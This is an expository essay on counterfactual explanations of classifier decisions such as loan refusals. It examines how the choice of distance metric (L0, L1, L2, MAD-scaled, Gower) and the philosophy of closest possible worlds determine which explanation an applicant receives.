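# Similarity metrics in counterfactual explanations: why the choice of nearest world matters

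## What a counterfactual explanation says and who relies on it

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a model would have made a different decision if certain inputs had had specific other values. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the branch of computer science concerned with making the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers mostly propose them for decisions that affect people, such as those about loans, bail, hiring or medical treatment. Many different changes would usually have reversed such a decision, so the explanation gives the nearest one, which leaves the case closest to how it actually was. Which change is nearest depends on the distance measure, so two measures can produce different explanations of the same decision.

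The standard version of a counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper on automated decisions and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant whose annual income is £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it if her income had been £45,000.

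Income is a feature, one of the recorded facts about the applicant that go into the model. The model is a classifier, which sorts each case into one of a fixed set of classes, here "lend" or "refuse", often by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The inputs at which the answer switches make up the decision boundary. If only income varies, and more income always helps, the boundary is a single point on the income scale, and the bank's £45,000 lies at or just past it. If two features vary, the boundary is a line or a curve. With fifty, it is a surface that is impossible to draw, and any point just across it would serve as an explanation.

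Wachter and colleagues give a general template for counterfactual explanations. It includes the score the model returned, the values that certain variables had, other values they might have had, and the score the model would then have returned if "all other variables had remained constant".

That last clause ties the £45,000 to this applicant. The bank may well refuse someone else who earns £45,000 but has heavier debts. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) separate two guarantees. Under weak validity, putting the new values into this person's record changes the decision. Under strong validity, every record containing those values gets a different decision, whatever else is in it. They prove that no method can guarantee strong validity while always returning an explanation and including only changed values in it. An applicant who reads the bank's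 sentence as a general rule about incomes of £45,000 has therefore misread it.

A counterfactual explanation also describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues imagine a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" accurately describes her belief, even if the belief is unfounded. Similarly, the loan explanation can accurately describe a classifier that is wrong about who repays loans.

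They propose three aims for explanations of this kind:

- to help the person understand why the model reached its decision;
- to give her grounds to contest it;
- to show her what would have to change for a better result in future, under the current model.

The same £45,000 figure can serve all three purposes. She learns that her income counted. If the bank has her income wrong, she knows which entry to dispute, when she might otherwise have had to check thousands. And if she expects a pay rise, she can judge whether to apply again. But a single explanation may not serve all three purposes. It may rest on facts that are correct and that she cannot change, while omitting others that she could. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different explanations.

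### The search for the nearest case

Write x for the applicant's actual record, f for the model, y′ for the output she wanted, and x′ for a changed record. The distance function d(x, x′) scores how far the changed record lies from the real one. The task is then:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

The quantity on the left is proximity, and the condition on the right is validity, which means that the changed case gets the other decision. For a yes-or-no classifier, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) requires only that the decision at x′ differ from the decision at x, and it limits the search to plausible records.

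Wachter and colleagues relax the problem by turning the condition into a penalty:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the changed record's score and the score the applicant wanted. The second term is the distance between the changed record and the applicant's real one. The weight λ sets how much extra distance to accept for a smaller gap.

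Suppose income is the only feature, the bank's score is income in thousands of pounds, the wanted score is 45, and d is the change in income, also in thousands. The search minimises λ(x′ − 45)² + |x′ − 30|. With λ at 0.01, the penalty for missing the wanted score is too weak to change income at all, so the answer stays at 30 and explains nothing. With λ at 0.1 the answer is 40, which the bank would still refuse. At 1 it is 44.5, and at 10 it is 44.95. Taking the maximum over λ makes the penalty for any miss infinite, which restores the original condition. In practice the search raises λ step by step until the result is close enough. For a model of diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues sought counterfactuals with a score of 0.5 and got scores of 0.51.

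This calculation is much the same as training a neural network, except that training adjusts the model's weights and holds the data fixed, while here the weights stay fixed and the data change. Almost any software that can train a network can therefore run the search. The search uses the model's gradients (how the score responds to a small change in each input), so whoever runs it needs access to the model, even though the applicant never sees inside the black box of the title. The search may also miss the true minimum, so the "nearest" case is strictly the nearest one it found. Different random starting points can lead to different records, and Wachter and colleagues keep the best one and suggest offering the others as alternatives.

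Once λ is large enough, increasing it further changes the answer little. The distance function still affects the answer because it ranks all the valid records.

### Forerunners

Parts of this idea are decades older. Some classifiers compare a new case with stored ones, and the nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar stored case that belongs to a different class. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used it to measure confidence in a decision, with the user setting the threshold for accepting the result. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, report the view that this neighbour is the ancestor of counterfactuals in explainable AI. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, found few earlier papers that seriously used it as an explanation, and the ones that came close treated it more as a sign of confidence.

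Keane and Smyth use the example of a drink-driving app. A man of 80 kg has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app classifies him as over the limit. In a stored case, a man who matches him in every other respect drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. The stored case makes a very good explanation, and it is real, but such close neighbours are scarce. Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases from opposite sides of the boundary in twenty standard datasets, and in nearly all of them fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. A method that constructs x′ from scratch avoids this shortage, but x′ may not describe a real person.

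The other forerunner, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011), dealt with why a model had put a document in a given class. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the class, where removing only some of them would not. One web page was classified as adult content because of six words, including "welcome" and "enter". Those two words fit because such sites open with a page asking visitors to confirm their age. An explanation's size is its number of words, which amounts to a very simple distance function. Wachter and colleagues call this work the closest precedent in machine learning, and observe that the method does not extend easily to continuous quantities such as income, or even to adding words.

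Counterfactual explanations loosely resemble the explanations given by the rule-based expert systems of early AI. If a program recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, its explanation implies that it would not have recommended one had inflation been lower. But someone had to decide beforehand what counted as high inflation, whereas a counterfactual explanation of a modern classifier can relate the raw inputs directly to the decision.

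After 2017 the literature grew fast. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 distinct methods.

### Explaining a decision and advising on it

A refused applicant may ask why the bank turned her down and what she can do about it. Karimi and colleagues restate these questions as what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led her to have that profile. A counterfactual explanation answers the first question. Algorithmic recourse, in the sense of practical advice, answers the second, though Karimi and colleagues use the term for both answers. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) relays the point that an explanation shows people where they need to reach but not how to get there. The distinction is now standard, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) introduces it with a homeowner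 who wants a loan for renovations.

Explaining a decision requires knowing only how the model's inputs determine its output, but advising the applicant also requires knowing how those inputs affect one another in her life. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a small example, again with a loan. The lender approves the loan if income exceeds expenditure by at least 1 unit. An applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5, so she falls 0.5 short, and a correct explanation is that an income of 1.5 would have been enough. But suppose she spends a fraction α of any extra income. Her income must then rise by 0.5/(1 − α). If she spends half of the extra income, she needs a rise of 1, twice the rise in the explanation, and if she spends all of it, no rise is enough.

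Nothing in the explanation was false. It held expenditure constant, as the template requires, and her life did not.

Holding the other features constant is right for one of the three aims. If a clerk has mistyped an applicant's income, correcting it doesn't change the expenditure on the next line. Wachter and colleagues argue that they can do without a causal model partly because one important use of an explanation is to guide a check of the data, and data errors can reasonably be treated as independent of one another. They concede that unforeseen links between features may make an explanation a poor guide to future behaviour, but hold that it still helps people understand the past decision. That seems fair, but the applicant reads the same sentence in either case, with no indication of which use it is suited to.

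Another weakness of advice is that the bank may replace the model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the bank could agree by contract to grant the loan if she meets the stated terms within a set period. Such a promise would make the explanation much more valuable to her.

### Three readers

The provider is the organisation that runs the model and issues the explanation. At least three kinds of people outside its technical team may rely on that explanation.

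The person affected has all three aims above. She needs the explanation to name facts she can check and, if she wants to act on it, facts she can change. She sees only her own explanation, so she can't compare it with others.

An official with the power to override the model needs a reason to let a particular decision stand or to reverse it. How much an explanation helps depends on how the review works, and Wachter and colleagues consider several possible arrangements. If the official ignores the model and decides afresh, an explanation of the original decision may be informative but has no practical effect on the new one. If the official weighs the model's assessment, or checks the inputs and has the system decide again, the explanation can direct attention to a wrong entry or a dubious inference. An official is also likely to take the size of the change as a sign of how close the decision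 was. A refusal that £500 more would have reversed looks marginal, while one that needed £15,000 more looks safe. The reliability of this inference depends on the distance function used.

The auditor comes from outside the provider and wants to know about the model, or about the provider's explanations in general, more than about any one applicant. If the nearest case changes the applicant's race, a single explanation is enough to show that the decision depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because an explanation reports only some of the facts on which a decision depends. They expect large-scale statistics to be better for finding systematic bias. An auditor who uses explanations needs many of them, along with the rule that selected them.

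The official and the auditor are both overseers, people who must judge, override or approve the model's decisions. Martens and Provost had already divided the audience for explanations into customers, managers and developers. A customer wants to know why the system blocked a particular page. A manager has to answer that customer and sign off on the model, and a developer wants to find and fix the fault.

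### Somebody has to choose the distance

Suppose the bank's model would also have accepted the applicant on her actual £30,000 if she had been in her job for six years instead of two. There are now two valid explanations, one that adds £15,000 and one that adds four years. The model accepts both records, so its decisions don't determine which is nearer. That depends on how many pounds count as much as a year, and this rate is part of d.

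Wachter and colleagues call the choice of distance function "of particular importance" and offer theirs as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task. Researchers still use different measures. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, measures proximity by straight-line distance, with a count of mismatches for categorical features. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) scales each numerical change by how widely that feature varies in the data, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses Gower distance, an average of feature-by-feature differences. A systematic review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), lists many more measures and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that had established which measure matches people's sense of distance.

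The law does not specify a metric either. Karimi and colleagues quote a legal finding that there is no formal guidance on the proper metric for identifying the most salient reasons, and they conclude that a technical perspective alone cannot define it. For now, the provider's engineers set the rate between pounds and years or use their software library's default, and the letter to the applicant gives the £45,000 figure but not the rate.

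## Deciding what "nearest" should mean: the theory of possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues took the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophy. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have used possible worlds to say when a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true. The antecedent, A, is usually false, so checking whether A and the consequent, C, are true doesn't show whether the whole sentence is true.

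Stalnaker (1968) started from a recipe for deciding whether to believe a conditional, "if A, then C": add A to your beliefs, adjust the rest only as far as consistency requires, and see whether C then holds. He then replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world. In the resulting account, as Hájek describes it in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, the conditional is true if C holds in whichever of the worlds where A is true is most similar to ours. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, restates a slightly different condition that he published in 1973. For him, the conditional is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours overall than every world with A but not C. Both count the conditional as trivially true when A is impossible.

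The theory carries over to classifiers quite directly. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) treats each possible record as a world and uses a distance function over records as the similarity ordering. "She gets the loan" is true at a record if the classifier accepts it.

The theory needs similarity because extra detail in the antecedent can reverse a conditional. The applicant from the previous section would have got the loan on £45,000, but perhaps not on £45,000 with twice the debts. If the first claim had to hold at every world where she earns £45,000, the worlds with doubled debts would make it false. If we consider only the most similar worlds, both claims can stand. Amgoud and Cooper's weak and strong validity differ in much the same way.

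### Ties and missing edges

Stalnaker assumed that exactly one A-world is nearest. In the standard counterexample, which Hájek repeats, the composers Bizet and Verdi are imagined as compatriots. A world where both are French seems no nearer than one where both are Italian. On Lewis's account, it is then false that they would have been French and also false that they would have been Italian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, Stalnaker later answered that similarity is vague in the way colour is. Each claim is true on one permissible way of settling the vagueness, so neither is definitely true.

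Ties are easy to produce in a classifier. In *Counterfactual Reasoning via Grounded Distance*, Aguilera-Ventura, Herzig and colleagues describe a bank that considers whether an applicant has a permanent job, a monthly salary of at least €3,000, and EU citizenship. The bank refuses an EU citizen who has neither the job nor the salary. They show that her salary explains the refusal, since raising it alone would have reversed the decision. But according to their table of decisions, a permanent job alone would also have reversed it, so both accepted records are one change away from hers. A program that prints a single explanation has to pick one, and its choice may depend on the order in which it tries the features.

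Lewis also doubted the limit assumption, the claim that there is always a nearest world. For example, there is no nearest world in which a printed line that is actually one inch long is longer than that. A world where it measures 1.1 inches is nearer than one where it measures 1.2, a world where it measures 1.01 is nearer still, and the sequence has no end.

Whether a bank's model satisfies the limit assumption, that there is always a nearest world, can depend on whether its code uses ≥ or >. If the bank accepts incomes of £45,000 or more, the nearest accepted income is £45,000. If it accepts only incomes above £45,000, no accepted income is nearest, because the distances from the applicant's income get as close as you like to £15,000 without reaching it. Stalnaker replied to Lewis that in most contexts differences below some threshold don't count, such as anything under a millimetre in Lewis's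 example of the length of a line. For money the threshold can be a penny, so the bank could report £45,000.01. For a continuous score, the search must stop at some tolerance.

Lewis's truth condition doesn't need a nearest world, because it only requires some world with A and C to be nearer than every world with A but not C. Hájek argues that the consequences are unacceptable. Suppose a world is more similar to ours the closer my height there is to my actual height. Then if I were over seven feet tall, I would be under seven feet and one inch, under seven feet and half an inch, under seven feet and a third of an inch, and so on. No height over seven feet satisfies all of these. Hájek would therefore keep the limit assumption, but he objects that it makes "If I were at least seven feet tall, I would be exactly seven feet tall" true, with the height exact to infinitely many decimal places.

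A bank would be making the same odd claim if it told an applicant, "If we had accepted you, you would have been earning exactly £45,000." But £45,000 is an unremarkable result of a search for a minimum.

### Which facts to hold fixed

Similarity also changes with context. In Quine's example, Caesar is in command in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we hold fixed the weapons of 1950, or catapults if we hold fixed what he knew. Lewis allows either answer in a suitable context, but not both together. He counts the vagueness of "overall similarity" as a virtue of his analysis because counterfactuals are vague too. Quine, however, thought that such examples cast doubt on the whole idea of a systematic analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*.

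Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan asks whether she would have got it if she had been self-employed. One way to answer is to keep her income at £30,000 and change only her employment status. Another is to also change her income to what a self-employed person with her training would typically earn. The model may accept one of these records and refuse the other, and her question could refer to either.

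Lewis discusses a special case of this problem. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would ask only if there had been no quarrel, in which case Jack would help. Lewis calls this second argument back-tracking, because we infer a different past from a different present. He thinks we can briefly be persuaded to reason this way but normally hold the past fixed.

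The template that Wachter and colleagues use holds "all other variables" constant, which excludes back-tracking, such as reasoning that an applicant on £45,000 would have had a better degree. This is stricter than Lewis's usual standard, which fixes the past but lets later events change according to the laws of nature. The template also holds constant whatever the extra income would have caused, such as higher spending.

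### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine raised the best-known objection to Lewis. The sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, or at least we can imagine circumstances in which it would be. But a world where he presses the button, the mechanism fails and no war follows is far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. If the sentence's truth depends on what happens in the nearest world where he presses the button, it seems to be false.

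Lewis replied that our offhand sense of similarity is the wrong one to use. He proposed starting from counterfactuals we already know to be true and looking for a similarity ordering that makes them true. He supposed that in the actual world the laws of nature are deterministic, the button works perfectly and Nixon never presses it. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon does press it. A "miracle" here is an event that breaks the actual world's laws.

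| World | Miracles | Match with the actual world | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | A small one just before the press, perhaps a few extra neurons firing | Perfect until then, poor afterwards | Holocaust |
| w2 | None | Never perfect, even in the remote past | A different history throughout |
| w3 | A small one before the press and another that stops the signal | Perfect before, only approximate afterwards | No holocaust |
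| w4 | A small one before the press and a vast one that removes every trace of it | Perfect before and again soon afterwards | No holocaust |

World w3 is the one Fine had in mind. It closely resembles ours, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the click is on tape, and his gin bottle is emptier. Erasing all such traces, as in w4, would take many different miracles in many places.

For Fine's sentence to be true, w1 has to be the nearest. It beats w2 only if a long stretch of perfect match is worth a small miracle. It beats w3 only if approximate match is not worth even a small miracle, and w4 only if a perfect match through the whole future is not worth a vast one. Lewis drew up his priorities accordingly:

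1. Most important, avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, make the region of space and time that matches perfectly as large as possible.
3. After that, avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give approximate similarity in particular facts little or no weight, even where the facts matter greatly to us.

Fine objected that nearness gives the wrong result in the Nixon example, and Lewis answered the example as posed with an ordering that gives the right result. But Lewis chose the ordering for that purpose, so the example is not evidence for it. The ordering has to be tested on other cases, where it does worse.

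Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* describes a cook named Gretta who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. If she hadn't, the past should have been the same and the future different. Lewis gets this result by assuming that a small miracle before 8:00 can stop her, while a miracle after 8:00 that kept the future the same would have to create the cooked egg, her memories and every other trace of the event.

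Elga shows that a small miracle after 8:00 is enough. He starts with the state of the world at 8:05, shifts a few molecules in the pan, and runs the laws of physics backwards. Without the shift, the egg would uncook and leap into its shell, which requires precisely coordinated motion in the pan and the air. The shift destroys that coordination, so in the altered history the egg sits in the pan and Gretta never cracked it. The traces of her cracking it remain after 8:05, but they are misleading. This world contains one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 on, so Lewis's priorities give no reason to rank it behind the ordinary world in which she doesn't crack the egg. Elga's construction removes an event that happened, so it doesn't obviously carry over to the Nixon case, where the supposition adds one. But it does undermine the general account that Lewis built on that case.

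Hájek attacks the second priority with a simpler example. He did not click his fingers last year. On Lewis's ranking, if he had, he would have done so at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, because the later the click, the longer the perfect match with actual history. The same would be true of everyone else who did not click their fingers that year. This seems to me a decisive objection to the priority as Lewis wrote it, though a weaker version that required plenty of perfect match, without maximising it, might survive.

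Even when people agree on the aspects of similarity, someone has to combine them into one ordering. Kroedel and Huber argue in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* that this runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting under which no rule for merging several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A numerical distance function can avoid this result because it uses the sizes of differences as well as their order, but it then needs an exchange rate between features, like the one the bank's engineers set between pounds and years.

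Lewis's list is of little use to those engineers. A loan record contains no laws of nature to violate. Sparsity comes closest to his second priority, since it leaves most features exactly as they were. Proximity looks more like the approximate similarity that he ranked last. Wachter and colleagues consider their method closer to the "mini-surgeries" of Judea Pearl's causal models than to Lewis's miracles. They note that philosophers have long debated such metrics without agreeing, and leave the question for later work.

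### The trouble with "most"

Some of Hájek's objections apply however one defines similarity. He argues that considering only the nearest A-worlds is a mistake because the others can matter too. Nearly everyone he has asked judges "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" false, since Baghdad is not in Italy. But if we are more likely to travel to Rome, the nearest world in which we are in either city may well be one where we are in Rome, which would make the sentence true. The same problem arises with chance. If an untossed fair coin had been tossed, it might have landed either way, so an ordering that puts heads-worlds nearer for any reason wrongly implies that it would have landed heads.

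Hájek also asks why similarity to the actual world should matter at all. Suppose you arrive a minute early for an appointment after a long journey. Getting lost very briefly would have changed the least, so a similarity account implies that if you had got lost, you would still have been on time. But the most likely way to get lost may have been to miss a turning and arrive half an hour late. Hájek regards counterfactuals as predictions from a hypothetical starting point, and nobody predicts the future by assuming that it will resemble the past as closely as possible. He would replace similarity with the chance of the consequent C given the antecedent A.

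Defenders of similarity can reply that, as Lewis said, their ordering need not follow intuition. Hájek answers that the further the ordering departs from ordinary resemblance, the more its defenders have to explain what it is. I think he is right, and it is fair to demand the same explanation from a software library that reports the "nearest" case.

### Running the search backwards

These disputes concern which counterfactuals are true. A counterfactual explanation raises a different problem, because the people who produce it run the procedure in reverse:

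- A philosopher fixes the antecedent A, finds the nearest A-worlds, and checks whether C holds there.
- An explainer fixes the outcome, finds the nearest record that has it, and reports how that record differs from the real one. The differences become the antecedent.

In the philosophers' procedure, changing how worlds are ordered can make a true counterfactual false. A valid counterfactual explanation that holds everything else constant is true of the model whichever distance function the provider used to find it. "If your income had been £45,000 and every other entry had stayed the same" describes exactly one record, so that record is the nearest one fitting the description under any distance. The model must accept this record for the explanation to be valid, so the explanation is true on both Stalnaker's account and Lewis's.

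The choice of distance determines which of the true statements the applicant receives. The two in the previous section were £15,000 more income or four more years in the job. If a year counts as much as £5,000, the income change has a distance of 3 and the job change a distance of 4, so the income change appears in the letter. If a year counts as much as £3,000, the distances are 5 and 4, and the job change appears instead. The two changes are equally distant when a year counts as much as £3,750. Both letters are accurate, but an applicant who receives one may well conclude that the other feature did not matter.

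A true explanation can leave out a more important one. Asher and colleagues describe a woman on €50,000 a year whose bank tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan on €100,000. In their example, she would also have got it on €50,000 if she had been a man. A distance function that counts a change of sex as a very large distance would keep this second explanation out of the bank's letter.

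Lewis chose a similarity ordering by adjusting it until it gave the right verdicts on counterfactuals he already knew to be true or false. That method cannot work here, because an engineer can get the right verdict for any complete record by querying the model, without using a distance. The verdicts are therefore no basis for preferring one distance to another, and the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues mention the person's capabilities, which features can change, and ethical or legal requirements for disclosure.

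### When the distance changes what is true

The guarantee depends on the full wording, which real letters shorten. In the previous section, the bank wrote only "if her income had been £45,000", leaving the reader to assume that nothing else changed. If every extra change adds to the distance, the nearest record with that income is the one with no other changes, and the short sentence is true. But if the distance function accounts for how features vary together, the nearest record with an income of £45,000 might also have a larger mortgage, and the model might refuse it.

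The truth of a counterfactual depends more on how distance is measured when its antecedent is vague. For an applicant earning £30,000, "if you had earned more, you would have got the loan" is false if distance is counted in whole pounds, because the nearest higher income is £30,001, which the bank refuses. If no difference smaller than £20,000 counts, the nearest higher income is £50,000 and the sentence is true. "If you had earned at least £45,000" has the fault that Hájek found in "most". If the model accepts £45,000 but refuses incomes above £90,000 because they don't fit the applicant's stated occupation, the sentence is true, since the nearest qualifying income is £45,000. An applicant on £95,000 who relied on it would still be turned down.

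Whether a change is "the smallest" also depends on the distance metric. The statement "raising your income was the smallest change that would have worked" is true of the bank's model if the metric treats a year as equivalent to £5,000, but false if it treats a year as equivalent to £3,000. An official who takes a small change to mean that the application was narrowly refused therefore needs to know the rate used to convert years to pounds.

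Claims about the applicant's life depend on similarity in the way that Lewis and his critics discuss. Perhaps she could have earned £45,000 last year only by moving to a new employer. She would then have only just started her job when she applied, and the bank might have refused her anyway. The nearest world might be one where she moved or one where her old employer gave her a large rise. Which one is nearer depends on facts about her and her employer that the model doesn't contain. Causal models, which a later section covers, are used to work out what would have followed from a change like this.

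### Supposing a different race

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) examine this difficulty in its hardest case, which is race. In their example, Nora applies for a mortgage and is denied. The statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" requires a version of Nora with a different race and everything else the same. They ask what race would have to be for such a person to make sense.

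Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. On the essentialist view, race is an inherited biological trait, like hair texture, and could in principle be changed without changing anything else about the person. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated. Sceptics hold that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power create racial categories, so Nora's race is bound up with how others have treated her and where she has been able to live and study. Changing her race while holding all of that constant leaves out much of what race is on this view. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that using the counterfactual tends to commit people to essentialism, the only one of the three views they think nobody should hold.

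The argument is strong when applied to Nora, but weaker against a statement about the model. If the record has a column for race, anyone with access can change the entry, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. This test has a definite answer regardless of what race is. But the decision may also depend on her address or first language, which can stand in for race, and changing one column would miss that. The section on discrimination covers how auditors deal with such stand-ins.

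Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that similarity is vague. Different orderings of worlds can give contradictory answers about the same counterfactual, and they doubt that there is a neutral way to choose between orderings. They ask how Lewis's priorities would apply to social facts, where it is unclear what would count as a large violation. They list his fourth priority as securing approximate similarity, without mentioning that he gave it little or no weight. This omission matters somewhat because many distance functions for data measure approximate similarity.

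They ask developers to write down how they chose their definition of similarity, what they gave up by choosing one set of similar worlds over another, and whether the criteria are socially warranted. For a loan model, this would at least record how many pounds are treated as equivalent to one year, so that an overseer could dispute it.

### Counting differences

If logic favours any particular distance, the obvious candidate is Hamming distance, the number of basic yes-or-no facts on which two worlds differ. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that it suffices for two of Lewis's logics, VC and VCU. VC, which Lewis took as his official logic of counterfactuals, assumes that no other world is as close to a given world as that world is to itself. VCU adds that every world can be compared from the standpoint of every other. Given an unlimited supply of basic facts, any formula that can be true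 in a model of either logic can also be true in a model of the same logic that measures similarity by Hamming distance.

This is surprising at first, because Hamming distance is symmetric and Lewis's orderings need not be. Suppose that from world w, v is nearer than u; from v, u is nearer than w; and from u, w is nearer than v. No symmetric distance fits all three, since the distance from w to v would have to be smaller than itself. The proof copies the worlds into a branching tree, where such cycles can't arise, and then gives them extra facts that the formula never mentions. Each extra fact on which two worlds differ adds to the distance between them, so with enough of these "hidden variables", Hamming distance can reproduce the ordering that the formula requires.

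That is also why the theorem doesn't establish which distance to use. The applicant with no permanent job and a low salary has two accepted alternatives, each one change away. If we add a hidden fact that differs only in the permanent-job alternative, that alternative becomes two changes away and the higher salary is nearer. If the hidden fact differs only in the higher-salary alternative instead, the permanent job is nearer. Because the measure can represent both orderings, it gives no reason to prefer either.

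Hájek similarly argues that Stalnaker and Lewis would get the same logic, accepting and rejecting the same argument forms, if they ordered worlds by size, beauty or smelliness, or even put the least similar worlds first. This fits the history given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says that similarity analyses were developed mainly to study which inferences are valid, and that attempts to extend them to the truth of particular counterfactuals drew intense criticism.

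A bank's records have a fixed set of columns, so counting changed columns is a substantive choice. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues call this count, the Hamming distance, the "right" measure for explaining classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, on the grounds that the inputs are mutually independent. A program can set each input separately, but among loan applicants, people with permanent jobs probably earn more than people without them. A plain count treats job type and income as unrelated.

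## Choosing a distance for tabular data

A loan file is tabular data, with one row for each applicant and one column for each feature. Amgoud and Cooper observe that the existing methods for finding the nearest changed record all share one definition and differ only in the distance they use.

A small model is enough to show how much the measure matters. Suppose a bank computes

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings

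with both amounts in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 2.4. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 4 scores 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, so she is 0.5 short. An extra €10,000 of income would close the gap. So would an extra €5,000 of savings, or any mixture of the two that adds 0.5.

### Counting, adding and squaring changes

Let x_k be her value for feature k, and x′_k the value in the changed record. The simplest distances are:

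- L0: the number of features for which x′_k differs from x_k
- L1, or Manhattan distance: Σ |x_k − x′_k|
- L2, or Euclidean distance: √Σ (x_k − x′_k)²

L0 measures sparsity by counting the features that change, and for yes/no features it is the Hamming distance from the previous section. In the loan example it produces a tie, since raising income alone and raising savings alone each change one feature. It also ignores the size of a change, so raising income to 40 or to 400 gives the same distance. A provider that uses L0 needs a second measure to choose between counterfactuals that change the same number of features. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a systematic review, adds that L0 is very hard to minimise efficiently because it has no usable gradient.

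Under L1, changing savings alone gives a distance of 5 and changing income alone gives 10, so the nearest case has €5,000 more savings and the same income. Under L2, the nearest case has €2,000 more income and €4,000 more savings. Its distance is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5, which is less than the 5 for changing savings alone.

Minimizing L1 distance changes few features because each extra unit of change in a feature adds the same amount to the distance, however much that feature has already changed. An extra €1,000 of savings always adds 1 to the distance and 0.10 to the score, while an extra €1,000 of income adds the same distance but only 0.05 to the score. Savings raise the score more per unit of distance for the fifth €1,000 as well as the first, so the nearest counterfactual changes only savings.

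Under L2, each further increase in a feature adds more to the sum of squares than the one before. The first €1,000 of savings adds 1 and the fifth adds 9, because 5² − 4² = 9. Well before the fifth, raising income a little improves the score by the same amount while adding less to the sum. The sum is smallest when the last euro of savings and the last euro of income give the same improvement in score relative to what they add to it. For a linear score, this makes the changes proportional to the weights. Savings have twice the weight of income here, so they change by twice as much.

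On a plot of two features, the records at a given L1 distance from the applicant form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where only one feature changes. The records at a given L2 distance form a circle. If each shape expands until it touches the bank's boundary line, the diamond normally touches it at a corner, while the circle touches it at a point between the axes.

L1 doesn't guarantee a single change. If the applicant can raise her savings by at most €3,000, L1 combines that increase with €4,000 more income. A curved decision boundary can also lead to more than one change. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), the paper behind the DiCE software library, therefore adds a step after the search that restores slightly changed numerical features to their original values for as long as the new decision holds.

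### Putting features on a common scale

All these answers depend on the units. If the bank stored savings in euros and income in thousands, the L1 distance would be 5,000 for the savings change and 10 for the income change, so the income change would be nearer. The nearest change under L2 would add €10,000 to income and two cents to savings. Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, note that in nearest-neighbour classification a feature that runs from 1 to 1,000 usually overpowers one that runs from 1 to 10. In a counterfactual search, changing the feature with the larger numbers adds more to the distance, so that feature tends to remain unchanged.

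The usual remedy is to divide each difference by some measure s_k of how widely the feature varies in the data. Scaled L1 is then

Σ |x_k − x′_k| / s_k

For s_k, Wachter and colleagues chose the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Take five applicants with savings of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 90. The median is 4, the distances from it are 3, 1, 0, 2 and 86, and the median of those distances is 2. If the richest applicant had savings of 9 instead of 90, the MAD would still be 2, while the standard deviation would fall from about 35 to under 3. Wachter and colleagues wanted this resistance to outliers. They also wanted changes in a feature to add less to the distance when that feature varies widely across the data.

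Suppose the spreads are 8 for income and 2 for savings. The income change now has a distance of 10/8 = 1.25 and the savings change has a distance of 5/2 = 2.5, so scaled L1 gives the income change, whereas raw L1 gave the savings change. Scaled L2 gives €8,000 more income and €1,000 more savings.

Gower distance and HEOM, the Heterogeneous Euclidean-Overlap Metric, use the range, meaning the largest value in the data minus the smallest. Both start from the same score for each feature:

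- δ_k = |x_k − x′_k| / range_k for a number
- δ_k = 0 if a category stays the same, and 1 if it changes

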